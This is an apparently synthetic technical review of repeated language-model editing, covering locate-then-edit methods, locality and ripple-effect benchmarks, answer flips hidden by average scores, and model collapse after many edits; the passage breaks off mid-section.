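# Detecting the Hidden Behavioral Side Effects of Repeated Model Editing

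## How models are edited repeatedly and how the result is scored

Model editing changes how a trained language model responds on a chosen fact or behavior, without retraining it. An edit might replace the name of a company's chief executive, correct a wrong date or stop the model from giving out hazardous knowledge. Because facts keep changing, maintainers tend to edit a model repeatedly, and each new edit changes a model that earlier edits have already altered.

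After an edit, researchers usually check whether the model gives the new answer and whether its average score on general tests has held up. A model can pass both checks and still have side effects, which are unintended changes in how it behaves on questions the edit wasn't meant to affect. Finding them takes some understanding of what an edit does to a model and what the common scores measure.

### Weights, activations and probabilities

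A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a good model puts most of the probability on "Seattle". Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At this level, a fact the model seems to know is a high probability for one token after certain text.

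The weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. A model of 8 billion parameters has about 8 billion weights, most of them in large matrices in a stack of layers. Activations are the temporary vectors of numbers that a particular text produces as one matrix after another multiplies them. An edit changes weights, which changes the activations and probabilities for the edited question and, to some degree, for other text that passes through the edited matrix.

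Retraining a model from scratch every time a fact changes costs too much. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of open models, on about 15 trillion tokens. Facts also go out of date quickly. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and drew 506,035 question-and-answer pairs from the changes. Five open models failed on about 82% of them. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, is cheaper than retraining. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard objection that broad fine-tuning can change unrelated behavior in ways that are hard to predict, but this objection also applies to editing.

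### Ways of changing a trained model

Locate-then-edit methods compute a direct change to one or a few weight matrices. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find which weights to edit, they ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise on the tokens that name the subject, which usually made it lose the answer. They repeated the noisy run, restoring single activation vectors to their clean values to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect ran through the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers,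 which are pairs of matrices that process each token separately.

ROME rewrites the second matrix of one such block. MEMIT, a successor from the same group, writes many facts at once across several layers. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to directions that leave a sample of existing facts unchanged.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 4 columns in B and 4 rows in A, training adjusts only 32,768 numbers. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of examples needed to change a single fact at hundreds or more with LoRA and at one with ROME.

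Other methods keep new facts in an external memory and use it when a question seems to match. In the simplest version, retrieval, Thede and colleagues stored each updated question with its answer. For every incoming question, they fetched the two most similar entries and gave them to the model. WISE, an editor built for many successive edits, instead stores altered copies of weight matrices and uses them when a question falls within an edit's scope.

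Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen knowledge or content, such as a copyrighted book or hazardous biology. Developers usually train the model further to make the unwanted text less likely, or to scramble the activations that text produces, while keeping the model's behavior stable on a second set of texts. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts editing and unlearning in one framework, as two ways of updating a model's knowledge. That seems right for studying side effects, because in both cases a model changed for a narrow purpose still has to answer everything else.

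Changing weights directly is not the obvious choice for adding very large numbers of new facts. In Thede and colleagues' comparison, retrieval beat the specialized editors on every measure and at most doubled the running time, although it helped little with questions that chain two new facts together. LoRA also beat ROME, MEMIT and WISE at that scale, especially when the researchers blended each round of training with the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues have since made about 20,000 single edits directly to the weights without clear degradation, by limiting how much the weights grow over many edits, but this is still a small fraction of half a million.

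### The locate-then-edit update

ROME and its relatives treat a weight matrix as a lookup table. The matrix multiplies an input vector, the key, to produce an output vector, the value. The key k represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value carries the information the model retrieves about it. Meng and colleagues compute k by averaging activations at the subject's last token over a set of short texts that end in its name. They then search for a new value, v_new, that makes the model predict the new answer, such as "Paris", while keeping its predictions about what kind of thing the subject is close to the original ones.

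The change to the matrix W is then

ΔW = (v_new − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Wk is the matrix's current output for k, so v_new − Wk is the change needed in that output. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. It reflects which directions are common among keys, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The top of the fraction is a column times a row, which makes a matrix, and the bottom is a single number. Multiplying the new matrix W + ΔW by k gives exactly v_new, because the fraction cancels. Of all the changes that achieve this, ΔW has the smallest average squared effect on the outputs for ordinary keys.

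A two-dimensional example shows how an edit affects other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v_new = (0, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), the shortfall is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so ΔW has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. But it also changes the output for (0.6, 0.8), a key for another subject, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), an unintended shift of (−0.6, 0.6). The size of the shift depends on the overlap between the two keys, which here is 0.6. Only keys with no overlap, such as (0, 1), keep their original output.

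A realistic C reduces this effect for common keys but increases it for rare ones. Suppose that ordinary text produces keys mostly along (0.6, 0.8), so that C equals 1 in that direction and 0.1 at right angles to it. The same edit then moves the output for (0.6, 0.8) by only about (−0.09, 0.09). But it moves the output for (0.8, −0.6) by about (−1.18, 1.18), compared with (−0.8, 0.8) when C is the identity. This happens because the formula minimizes an average in which inputs that are rare in Wikipedia text carry little weight.

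### One edit after another

Sequential editing applies each edit to the model produced by the previous edit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, write this as M_t = E(M_{t−1}, S_t), where the editing operation E takes the previous model and a set of new facts S_t and returns the next model. A step that writes several facts at once is a batch edit. A thousand facts can be added as a thousand single edits, ten batches of a hundred or one batch, and there is no reason to expect the same damage from each schedule.

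The two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a second edit restores the old output for the key (0.6, 0.8). The first key, (1, 0), now gives (0.36, 0.64) instead of the (0, 1) set by the first edit, so the second edit has partly undone the first. A batch method that solves for both keys together could satisfy both, and in this small example it could do so exactly. In a real model, thousands of keys overlap in a space of thousands of dimensions, and no single pair of keys explains the result.

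### The datasets and the scores

Most experiments draw their edits from two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) was originally a question-answering dataset. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 ZsRE records, each containing a factual statement, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. They also built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. Each contains a deliberately false edit, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, so that the model is unlikely to favor the new answer before it is edited. Each record also has two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighboring subjects, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is true.

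Four scores recur throughout the field:

- Edit success (also efficacy or reliability) is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited question.
- Paraphrase generalization is the same share for reworded versions of that question.
- Locality (also specificity) is the share of sampled unrelated questions whose answers stay the same after an edit.
- Benchmark utility is average accuracy on general tests, which researchers read as a sign that the model is unharmed.

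The locality score depends on which unrelated questions the tester samples. Meng and colleagues applied plain fine-tuning to one layer of GPT-2 XL as a baseline for ROME. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2% on ZsRE, but the score for neighboring subjects on CounterFact fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. They concluded that the ZsRE version is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because it samples from a huge space of facts, while an edit's side effects are most likely to appear close to the edited subject.

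Edit success scores can be misleading because datasets define success differently. ZsRE requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, while CounterFact requires only that it be more probable than the old answer. A model that has lost all its knowledge can therefore still score about 50% on CounterFact. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. After a long stream of single edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B scored 50.95% for edit success on CounterFact and 0.95% on ZsRE. Scores also depend on whether the test uses teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer and the model predicts only the next one. This gives the model part of the answer, which it wouldn't have in actual use.

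In the first ROME experiments, human readers noticed a loss of fluency that none of the automatic metrics had detected. Fifteen volunteers read text from models into which Meng and colleagues had inserted 50 different facts. They judged ROME's text consistent with the new fact more often than text from a restrained form of fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text less fluent.

Four more measures, from outside the editing literature, come up in the same experiments:

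- MMLU is a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so guessing scores 25%.
- Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a real text; a perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.
- KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p: sum p × log(p/q) over all the possible tokens, and the result is zero only if the two agree.
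- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random item from one group, say the model's right answers, gets a higher score than a random item from another group, say its wrong ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

### Why an average hides change

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly before a run of edits and 700 afterwards. Benchmark utility has not moved. The questions behind the score may look like this:

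| | Right after editing | Wrong after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Right before editing | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong before editing | 60 | 240 |

Sixty answers became wrong and sixty became right, so 120 of the 1,000 questions, or 12%, are answer flips, meaning questions on which the models before and after editing differ. About one in twelve of the 700 originally correct answers is now wrong. The score would also have stayed at 70% with no flips of this kind, or with 600 (300 in each direction).

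*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) documented this by comparing compressed models with their originals. Compression shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits or by leaving parts out. Under six ways of rounding the numbers inside the models, accuracy on seven tests stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Only the mildest of the six caused almost no switches. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

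Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance out, which is surprising because a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one, so random damage should lower the score. Dutta and colleagues traced the balance to the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Answers with small margins change more easily, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. For the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of that model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. Wrong answers that change also land on the right option more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

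Dutta and colleagues concede that a flip is only a warning, and that accuracy may be a good enough measure when the real task closely resembles the test. But free-form conversation is not much like a multiple-choice test. When GPT-4 judged two-turn dialogues, most compressed versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored about 5% below the original.

KL divergence can serve as an alternative to counting flips, but for a single question it doesn't determine whether the answer changed. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If an edit changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, the answer flips and the KL divergence is 0.08. If it changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the answer stays the same, yet the KL divergence is 0.10. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, has the same limitation, since it is 0.2 in both cases.

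Divergence measures predict changes in a model's most probable next token better over many tokens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals, and counted how often that token changed (the flip rate). The flip rate followed total variation almost one for one, with a median ratio of 1.05. The square root of KL divergence also tracked the flip rate well for a single model on a single body of text, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts. In pairs of compressed models from different settings whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL divergence was lower for the model with more flips in 11% of cases, while total variation was lower for that model in 1%.

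Compression is an imperfect stand-in for editing. Rounding disturbs weights throughout the model without a specific target, while an edit deliberately changes a few matrices. An edit should also change some answers, including those that depend on the edited fact. None of Felicio's nine kinds of disturbance was a fact edit, so the one-for-one ratio may not hold for edits, although the arithmetic of the average applies whatever caused the flips.

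### Who edits models, and which models researchers test

Nobody seems to have counted the people who edit facts in models that others use. The nearest evidence is about modification in general. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. It found that a growing group of developers compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models and pass them on. The evidence is clearer for removing a behavior. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 open models without their original safety refusals, from at least 1,055 publishers. Of all entries, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

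Fact editing takes little skill or money. Youssef and colleagues point to free toolkits such as EasyEdit, which can use MEMIT to make ten edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in almost 170 seconds. They also note that sharing platforms do not check what publishers have done to their models. Edited copies could therefore circulate unlabeled in unknown numbers.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues tested five models of that size, Liu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the slightly smaller GPT-J, and Li and colleagues relied mainly on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outsiders cannot edit their weights. The evidence on whether size matters is mixed. When Li and colleagues edited six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger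 ones lost benchmark accuracy more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT.

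## RippleEdits: testing the facts that depend on an edited fact

A locality score covers facts that an edit should leave unchanged, but some other facts should change along with the edited one. For example, a footballer who moves from a club in Paris to one in Miami also changes leagues. Researchers use "ripple effects" to mean the changes in other facts that follow, or should follow, from an edit. The usual benchmark for them is RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023).

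### Six criteria and one edit

Cohen and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Leonardo DiCaprio, citizenship, United States). They test facts within two steps of the edited subject or object in Wikidata, under six criteria:

- Logical generalization covers facts that follow from the edit by a rule. For example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling.
- Compositionality I combines the edited fact with a fact about its new object.
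- Compositionality II reaches the edited fact from a different subject.
- Subject aliasing repeats the edited question with another name for the subject.
- Preservation covers relations that can have several objects, where the other objects should remain.
- Relation specificity covers facts about the same subject that don't depend on the edited fact.

Suppose an edit changes DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, an example from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The criteria then lead to questions like these (the preservation row supposes that DiCaprio is also a German citizen):

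| Criterion | Question | Answer before | Answer after | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | What language does DiCaprio mainly use? | English | Arabic | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What is the currency of DiCaprio's country of citizenship? | US dollar | Syrian pound | Yes |
| Compositionality II | What citizenship does George DiCaprio's child hold? | United States | Syria | Yes |
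| Subject aliasing | What citizenship does Leonardo Wilhelm DiCaprio hold? | United States | Syria | Yes |
| Preservation | What citizenship does DiCaprio hold besides the Syrian one? | Germany | Germany | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is DiCaprio's mother? | Irmelin Indenbirken | Irmelin Indenbirken | No |

The first row is debatable, since gaining a new citizenship doesn't make a person speak Arabic. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two defensible answers. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but either person's father could change to match the other's. So the "correct" ripple sometimes depends on which rule the tester wrote down.

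### How Cohen and colleagues built and scored it

Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations from Wikidata and wrote question templates and logical rules for them by hand. They collected 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. These add up to 4,000, but the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000. The recent facts are real updates. The other edits are false and replace the correct object with another of the same type, such as making London the capital of France. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. In a hand check of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

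A test question counts toward the score only if the edit succeeded and the model answered the question correctly before the edit. An answer is correct if the right name or an alias of it appears in the next 20 tokens the model generates. Because the model answered every counted question correctly before the edit, a low score on relation specificity directly measures damage.

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models ranging from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. MEND trains small auxiliary networks to turn a fine-tuning update into a more local edit. Average accuracy for the three methods was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting, but results on the other criteria varied widely. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular subjects. The researchers suggest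 that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them.

The best results came from in-context editing, a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact before the question, in the form "Imagine that Syria would have been the country of citizenship of Leonardo DiCaprio". Averaged over the three sets of facts, it beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. For popular subjects on LLaMA, logical generalization was 57.2% with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME. Relation specificity was 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME, so after a single ROME edit, the model lost about four in five of the tested facts about the same subject.

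It is not settled why the prompt works better. A plausible explanation is that a fact in the prompt is available to the model at every step of working out an answer. ROME changes what one matrix returns for one subject, and nothing in the update formula connects that change to currencies or languages. A later result from Dong and colleagues fits this explanation. When they edited the weights of Llama 3 8B and then added the intermediate fact that a question relies on to the prompt, accuracy on the two compositionality criteria combined rose from 33.2% to 68.4%. However, in-context editing requires someone to supply the right fact with every question, which for thousands of edits means a retrieval system like the one Thede and colleagues tested.

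When an edited model answers incorrectly, it usually doesn't give its original answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each method and model. LLaMA edited with ROME gave its original answer in 20.5% of cases, declined to answer (with text such as "unknown") in 45%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in 34.5%. With in-context editing, 71% of failures were abstentions. All three outcomes lower accuracy equally, although a user would probably prefer "unknown" to a false name.

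### Results for newer editors

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, tried to reduce the overlap between keys that causes an edit to spread. Their method, also called SUIT, removes from each key the part that it shares with many other subjects. It also confines the change in the model's internal state to two directions, one that mainly promotes the new answer and one that mainly suppresses the old. They ran 100 single edits on popular subjects and measured accuracy in percent:

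| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

Logical generalization is still poor for all three. More surprisingly, SUIT does worse than AlphaEdit on relation specificity, even though its locality score on CounterFact was much higher (74.2% versus 31.0%) after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. The two tests differ in the number of edits as well as in the questions, but CounterFact asks about neighboring subjects, and a good score there evidently doesn't guarantee that other facts about the edited subject remain intact.

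The scores of exactly 100% may rest on few questions, because RippleEdits has only about one preservation question for every two popular edits, and the filters remove some of those. The zeros are odd, since MEMIT averaged 39.1% on compositionality II with GPT-2 XL in the original experiments. Scores from different papers are not safe to compare, since Dong and colleagues measured 75.7% for MEMIT on subject aliasing with Llama 3 8B, compared with 13.1% here.

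Dong and colleagues also wrote the dependent facts into the model. They mined 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, such as "one's mother is the spouse of one's father", had a language model reject those that don't generally hold, and kept about 180. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the procedure asks the model who Carol's spouse is and adds a second edit to the same batch, making that person Alice's mother. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. Edit success fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, mainly because MEMIT handles several facts about one subject badly. A variant that merges such facts kept edit success at 98.2%.

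Dong and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark. A question may depend on an intermediate fact from Wikidata, such as the city where a university is located. If the model never learned that fact or learned it incorrectly, it can reason correctly from the edit and still be marked wrong. Even when the researchers kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew, logical generalization without the extra edits was only 19.5%, so missing background knowledge isn't the main cause of the failures.

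### Why some facts move and others don't

Qin and colleagues explain the irregularity by how similarly the model stores two facts. For each fact they compute a gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the probability of the fact's answer. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is the question, a is the original answer, x is the edited fact, and y is the related fact. GradSim is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If both gradients have the same length and GradSim is 0.6, a tiny step along the gradient of x that raises the probability for x by 1 percentage point raises the probability for y by about 0.6 points. Real edits are larger and don't follow this gradient exactly, so experiments are needed to show whether the measure works.

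With ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the correlation between GradSim and success on the dependent facts reached 0.85. Similar gradients can also lead to illogical answers. After the citizenship edit, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the statement and its negation have very similar gradients. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. GradSim was near zero across languages, and in a bilingual Chinese–English model, an edit made in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

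Qin and colleagues note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. A bigger limitation for detecting side effects is that GradSim did not correlate significantly with results on preservation and relation specificity. It helps predict whether a dependent fact will update, but not whether an edit will damage facts that should stay the same.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) offers a second account, which deals with those bystanders. It argues that damage spreads among facts whose vectors lie close together inside the model, even if people would see no connection between them. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and measured the change in perplexity for each of about 30,000 facts. They grouped the facts by distance from the edit, using both links in the knowledge graph and similarity of the vectors.

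After one ROME edit, perplexity fell by 2.2 on facts directly linked to the edited one and rose by 4.7 on facts with no link to it. When distance was measured by vector similarity instead, the order was as expected, with perplexity rising by 1.1 on the nearest facts and falling by 1.0 on unconnected ones. After 50 closely related edits, perplexity had risen by 65 to 99 at every distance on both measures, which looks more like the start of a general collapse than a ripple.

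*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea on a larger model, GPT-J. It tested single edits with five methods. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit lost the largest share of these facts, 71.2%, although it is designed to protect a sample of existing knowledge. Losses were more common when a fact's key was close to the edited key, and this pattern was clearest where the keys of the facts to be kept were crowded together. Both results are expected from the overlap between keys in the update formula. Gradient similarity again tracked the wanted changes better than the unwanted ones.

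### Choosing test questions by the model's own similarity

If internal closeness drives the damage, questions about the edited person, or about related people, will miss part of it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) makes the same point about locality tests built around the edited entity. A tester can instead run a large pool of facts through the original model, save a vector for each from the layers that the edits will change, and pick the facts closest to the edited ones. The paper does this with one partial run of the model per fact, which takes much less compute than full gradients. With a thousand edits, the tester could score each candidate fact by its similarity to the closest edit.

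Wang and colleagues report that testing similar facts detected 90% of the total ripple effect with a tenth of the computation. That result comes from one small model, so I would not drop random questions or questions about the edited subjects because of it. Choosing questions by similarity also gives each model a different set, which makes scores hard to compare between models. Distance in meaning also has some value. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found in *RippleBench* that harm after unlearning was greatest near the removed topic and faded with semantic distance.

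### Ripples after many edits

Most ripple tests use single edits, even in papers that also study long runs. Park and colleagues tracked general ability over 5,000 edits but measured ripples on 100 separate ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does the same, with 2,000 edits for general ability and 100 for ripples. Dong and colleagues undid each edit before making the next in their main tests, but they also tried batches of simultaneous edits on Qwen2.5 1.5B. As the batch grew from 2 to 100 edits, logical generalization fell from 61.0% to 52.1% with the extra rule-based edits and stayed at about 22% without them.

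The closest thing to a ripple test after many sequential edits comes from Huang and colleagues. They applied 839 edits from the popular set in batches of ten. Their own method, JNO, plans an edit together with its neighborhood, which consists of related facts that should change and others that should stay. It chooses the new value vectors v_i for all the changing facts at once, by minimizing

Σ −log P(o_i | v_i) + α Σ (1 + d_i)‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + β Σ s_ij‖v_i − v_j‖²

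The first term makes each new answer o_i likely. The second keeps each value near the matrix's current output, and more strictly so when d_i is high, meaning that the key k_i points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to be kept. The third draws together the values of facts with nearby keys (s_ij is larger the closer the two keys are), because a matrix can't send almost identical keys to very different values without a large change. If the planned values still leave the new answers too unlikely, JNO skips the edit, which happened for 3.7% of requests on Llama 3 8B. The results for that model, in percent, were:

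| Score | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 95.2 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalization | 58.3 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| Compositionality I and II | 38.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 58.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 61.1 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 43.5 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 72.4 |
| Preservation | 37.6 | 41.4 | 47.6 | 63.8 |

MEMIT scores 58.3% on logical generalization here and under 19% in the single-edit tests, but this difference doesn't show that ripple effects improve over a long run of edits. Huang and colleagues gave every method the neighboring facts as additional edits, so part of the score may reflect facts the editor wrote in directly. The main results also give only one figure per method for the whole run, so they don't show whether the damage came early, late or steadily. A cleaner experiment would write only the requested facts and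 repeat the same ripple questions after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits.

Such an experiment would need an answer key that changes with the edits. If the twelfth edit makes DiCaprio Syrian and the seven-hundredth changes Syria's currency, the right answer to the currency question changes twice. The filters are also a problem, because a damaged model adopts fewer edits and so is tested on fewer questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* warns against comparing scores across conditions for this reason. The better editor succeeded on more edits, which were generally harder, and its logical generalization score was lower. Scoring every method on one fixed list of edits and questions would avoid this.

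Even a perfect ripple test would cover only facts that fit a short question with a known answer. Cohen and colleagues note that RippleEdits doesn't check distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. The benchmark is scored by checking for a name in 20 tokens of text. A model could become far too confident in its answers, refuse more requests or write in a different tone and still get the same score, as long as its output included "Syria".

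## When models collapse after many edits

Ripple tests depend on the edited model still working in general. After enough edits, many models score no better than chance on tests they used to pass, or they produce empty or meaningless text. Researchers call this collapse. It should be the easiest side effect of editing to detect, but the scores that editing papers usually report can miss it.

### Six editing methods on Llama 2 and Mistral

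In 2024, Li and colleagues edited the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, along with GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models. They inserted false facts from CounterFact, mostly one at a time, and tested the models at intervals, mainly on MMLU, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and CommonsenseQA.

They used ROME, MEMIT and MEND, plus three other methods. PMET is a refinement of MEMIT. KN looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and changes those. GRACE leaves the original weights alone and stores edits in an added module. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 45.9% on MMLU before editing. Its scores after editing, in percent, were:

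| Method | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.7 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| MEND | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| GRACE | 42.7 | 38.2 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KN | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores can drop below the 25% expected from guessing because the model had to write out its answer, and nonsense earns nothing.

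Llama 2's answers to one GSM8K question illustrate the decline. The question is about a program's total downloads over three months, and the correct answer is 366. After 10 ROME edits, the model still reasoned its way to 366. After 50, it wrote fluent but wrong arithmetic ending in 9, and after 100 it no longer gave a usable answer. With MEMIT, it answered 306 after 50 edits and 126 after 100. After 10 KN edits, it only repeated "in the English".

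Mistral was more fragile. PMET left Llama 2 almost unharmed after 1,000 edits, but it reduced Mistral's scores on all four tests to zero within 20. After 10 of those edits, Mistral's MMLU score was still 62.0%, compared with 62.3% before editing, but its CommonsenseQA score had already fallen from 69.5% to 37.9%. Li and colleagues' own results suggest that editing damages some abilities more than others before a model collapses, although their conclusion that it damages them to about the same extent holds after collapse. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 had lost 1.6 points on MMLU, while its GSM8K score had dropped from 14.4% to 9.9%.

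Their claim that chat models decline more slowly also has mixed support. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2's chat version did better than its base version, but Mistral's chat version scored zero on MMLU while its base version scored 24.6%. Some of the ROME scores for the two Llama 2 versions may also come from the wrong model, because their MMLU scores agree to within 0.1 points at every stage of editing, although the unedited models differ by 0.7 points.

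MEND's flat scores are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues measured general ability but not edit success, so the scores may have stayed flat simply because MEND's edits failed.

Finally, the researchers made 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET to Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL models. The edited models returned an empty string or random characters for any input. The researchers named this the "muting effect" and described it without giving scores.

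### Other early results

A model can also collapse after a single edit. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied KN, MEND, ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and 2. They tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization, dialogue and sentiment analysis. One KN edit, which changed less than 1% of the weights, reduced LLaMA 1's scores to nearly zero on all eight. With MEND and MEMIT, a single update usually did more damage when it contained more facts.

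Gu and colleagues mention a parallel paper by Gupta and colleagues that described both gradual and catastrophic forgetting, and both patterns appear in the table above. Under ROME, Llama 2 slipped at 20 edits, was near chance at 50 and had no measured ability left at 100. Under MEMIT, it barely changed for 100 edits but had collapsed by 500. Sudden failure is worse for a maintainer because a good score at one checkpoint is little help in predicting the next.

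None of these models or editors is current, and newer methods allow many more edits before a model collapses. The early results still matter because they led researchers to look for the mechanism behind collapse, and most of the fixes are based on that mechanism.

### How small overlaps add up

A locate-then-edit update changes the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens over a long run of edits. Multiplying all the updates by the key k_j of an untouched fact gives the total shift in that fact's output:

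shift_j = Σ p_ij δ_i, where p_ij = (k_iᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k_iᵀC⁻¹k_i)

Here δ_i is the change that edit i makes to the output for its own key, and p_ij is the overlap between the edited key and the untouched one.

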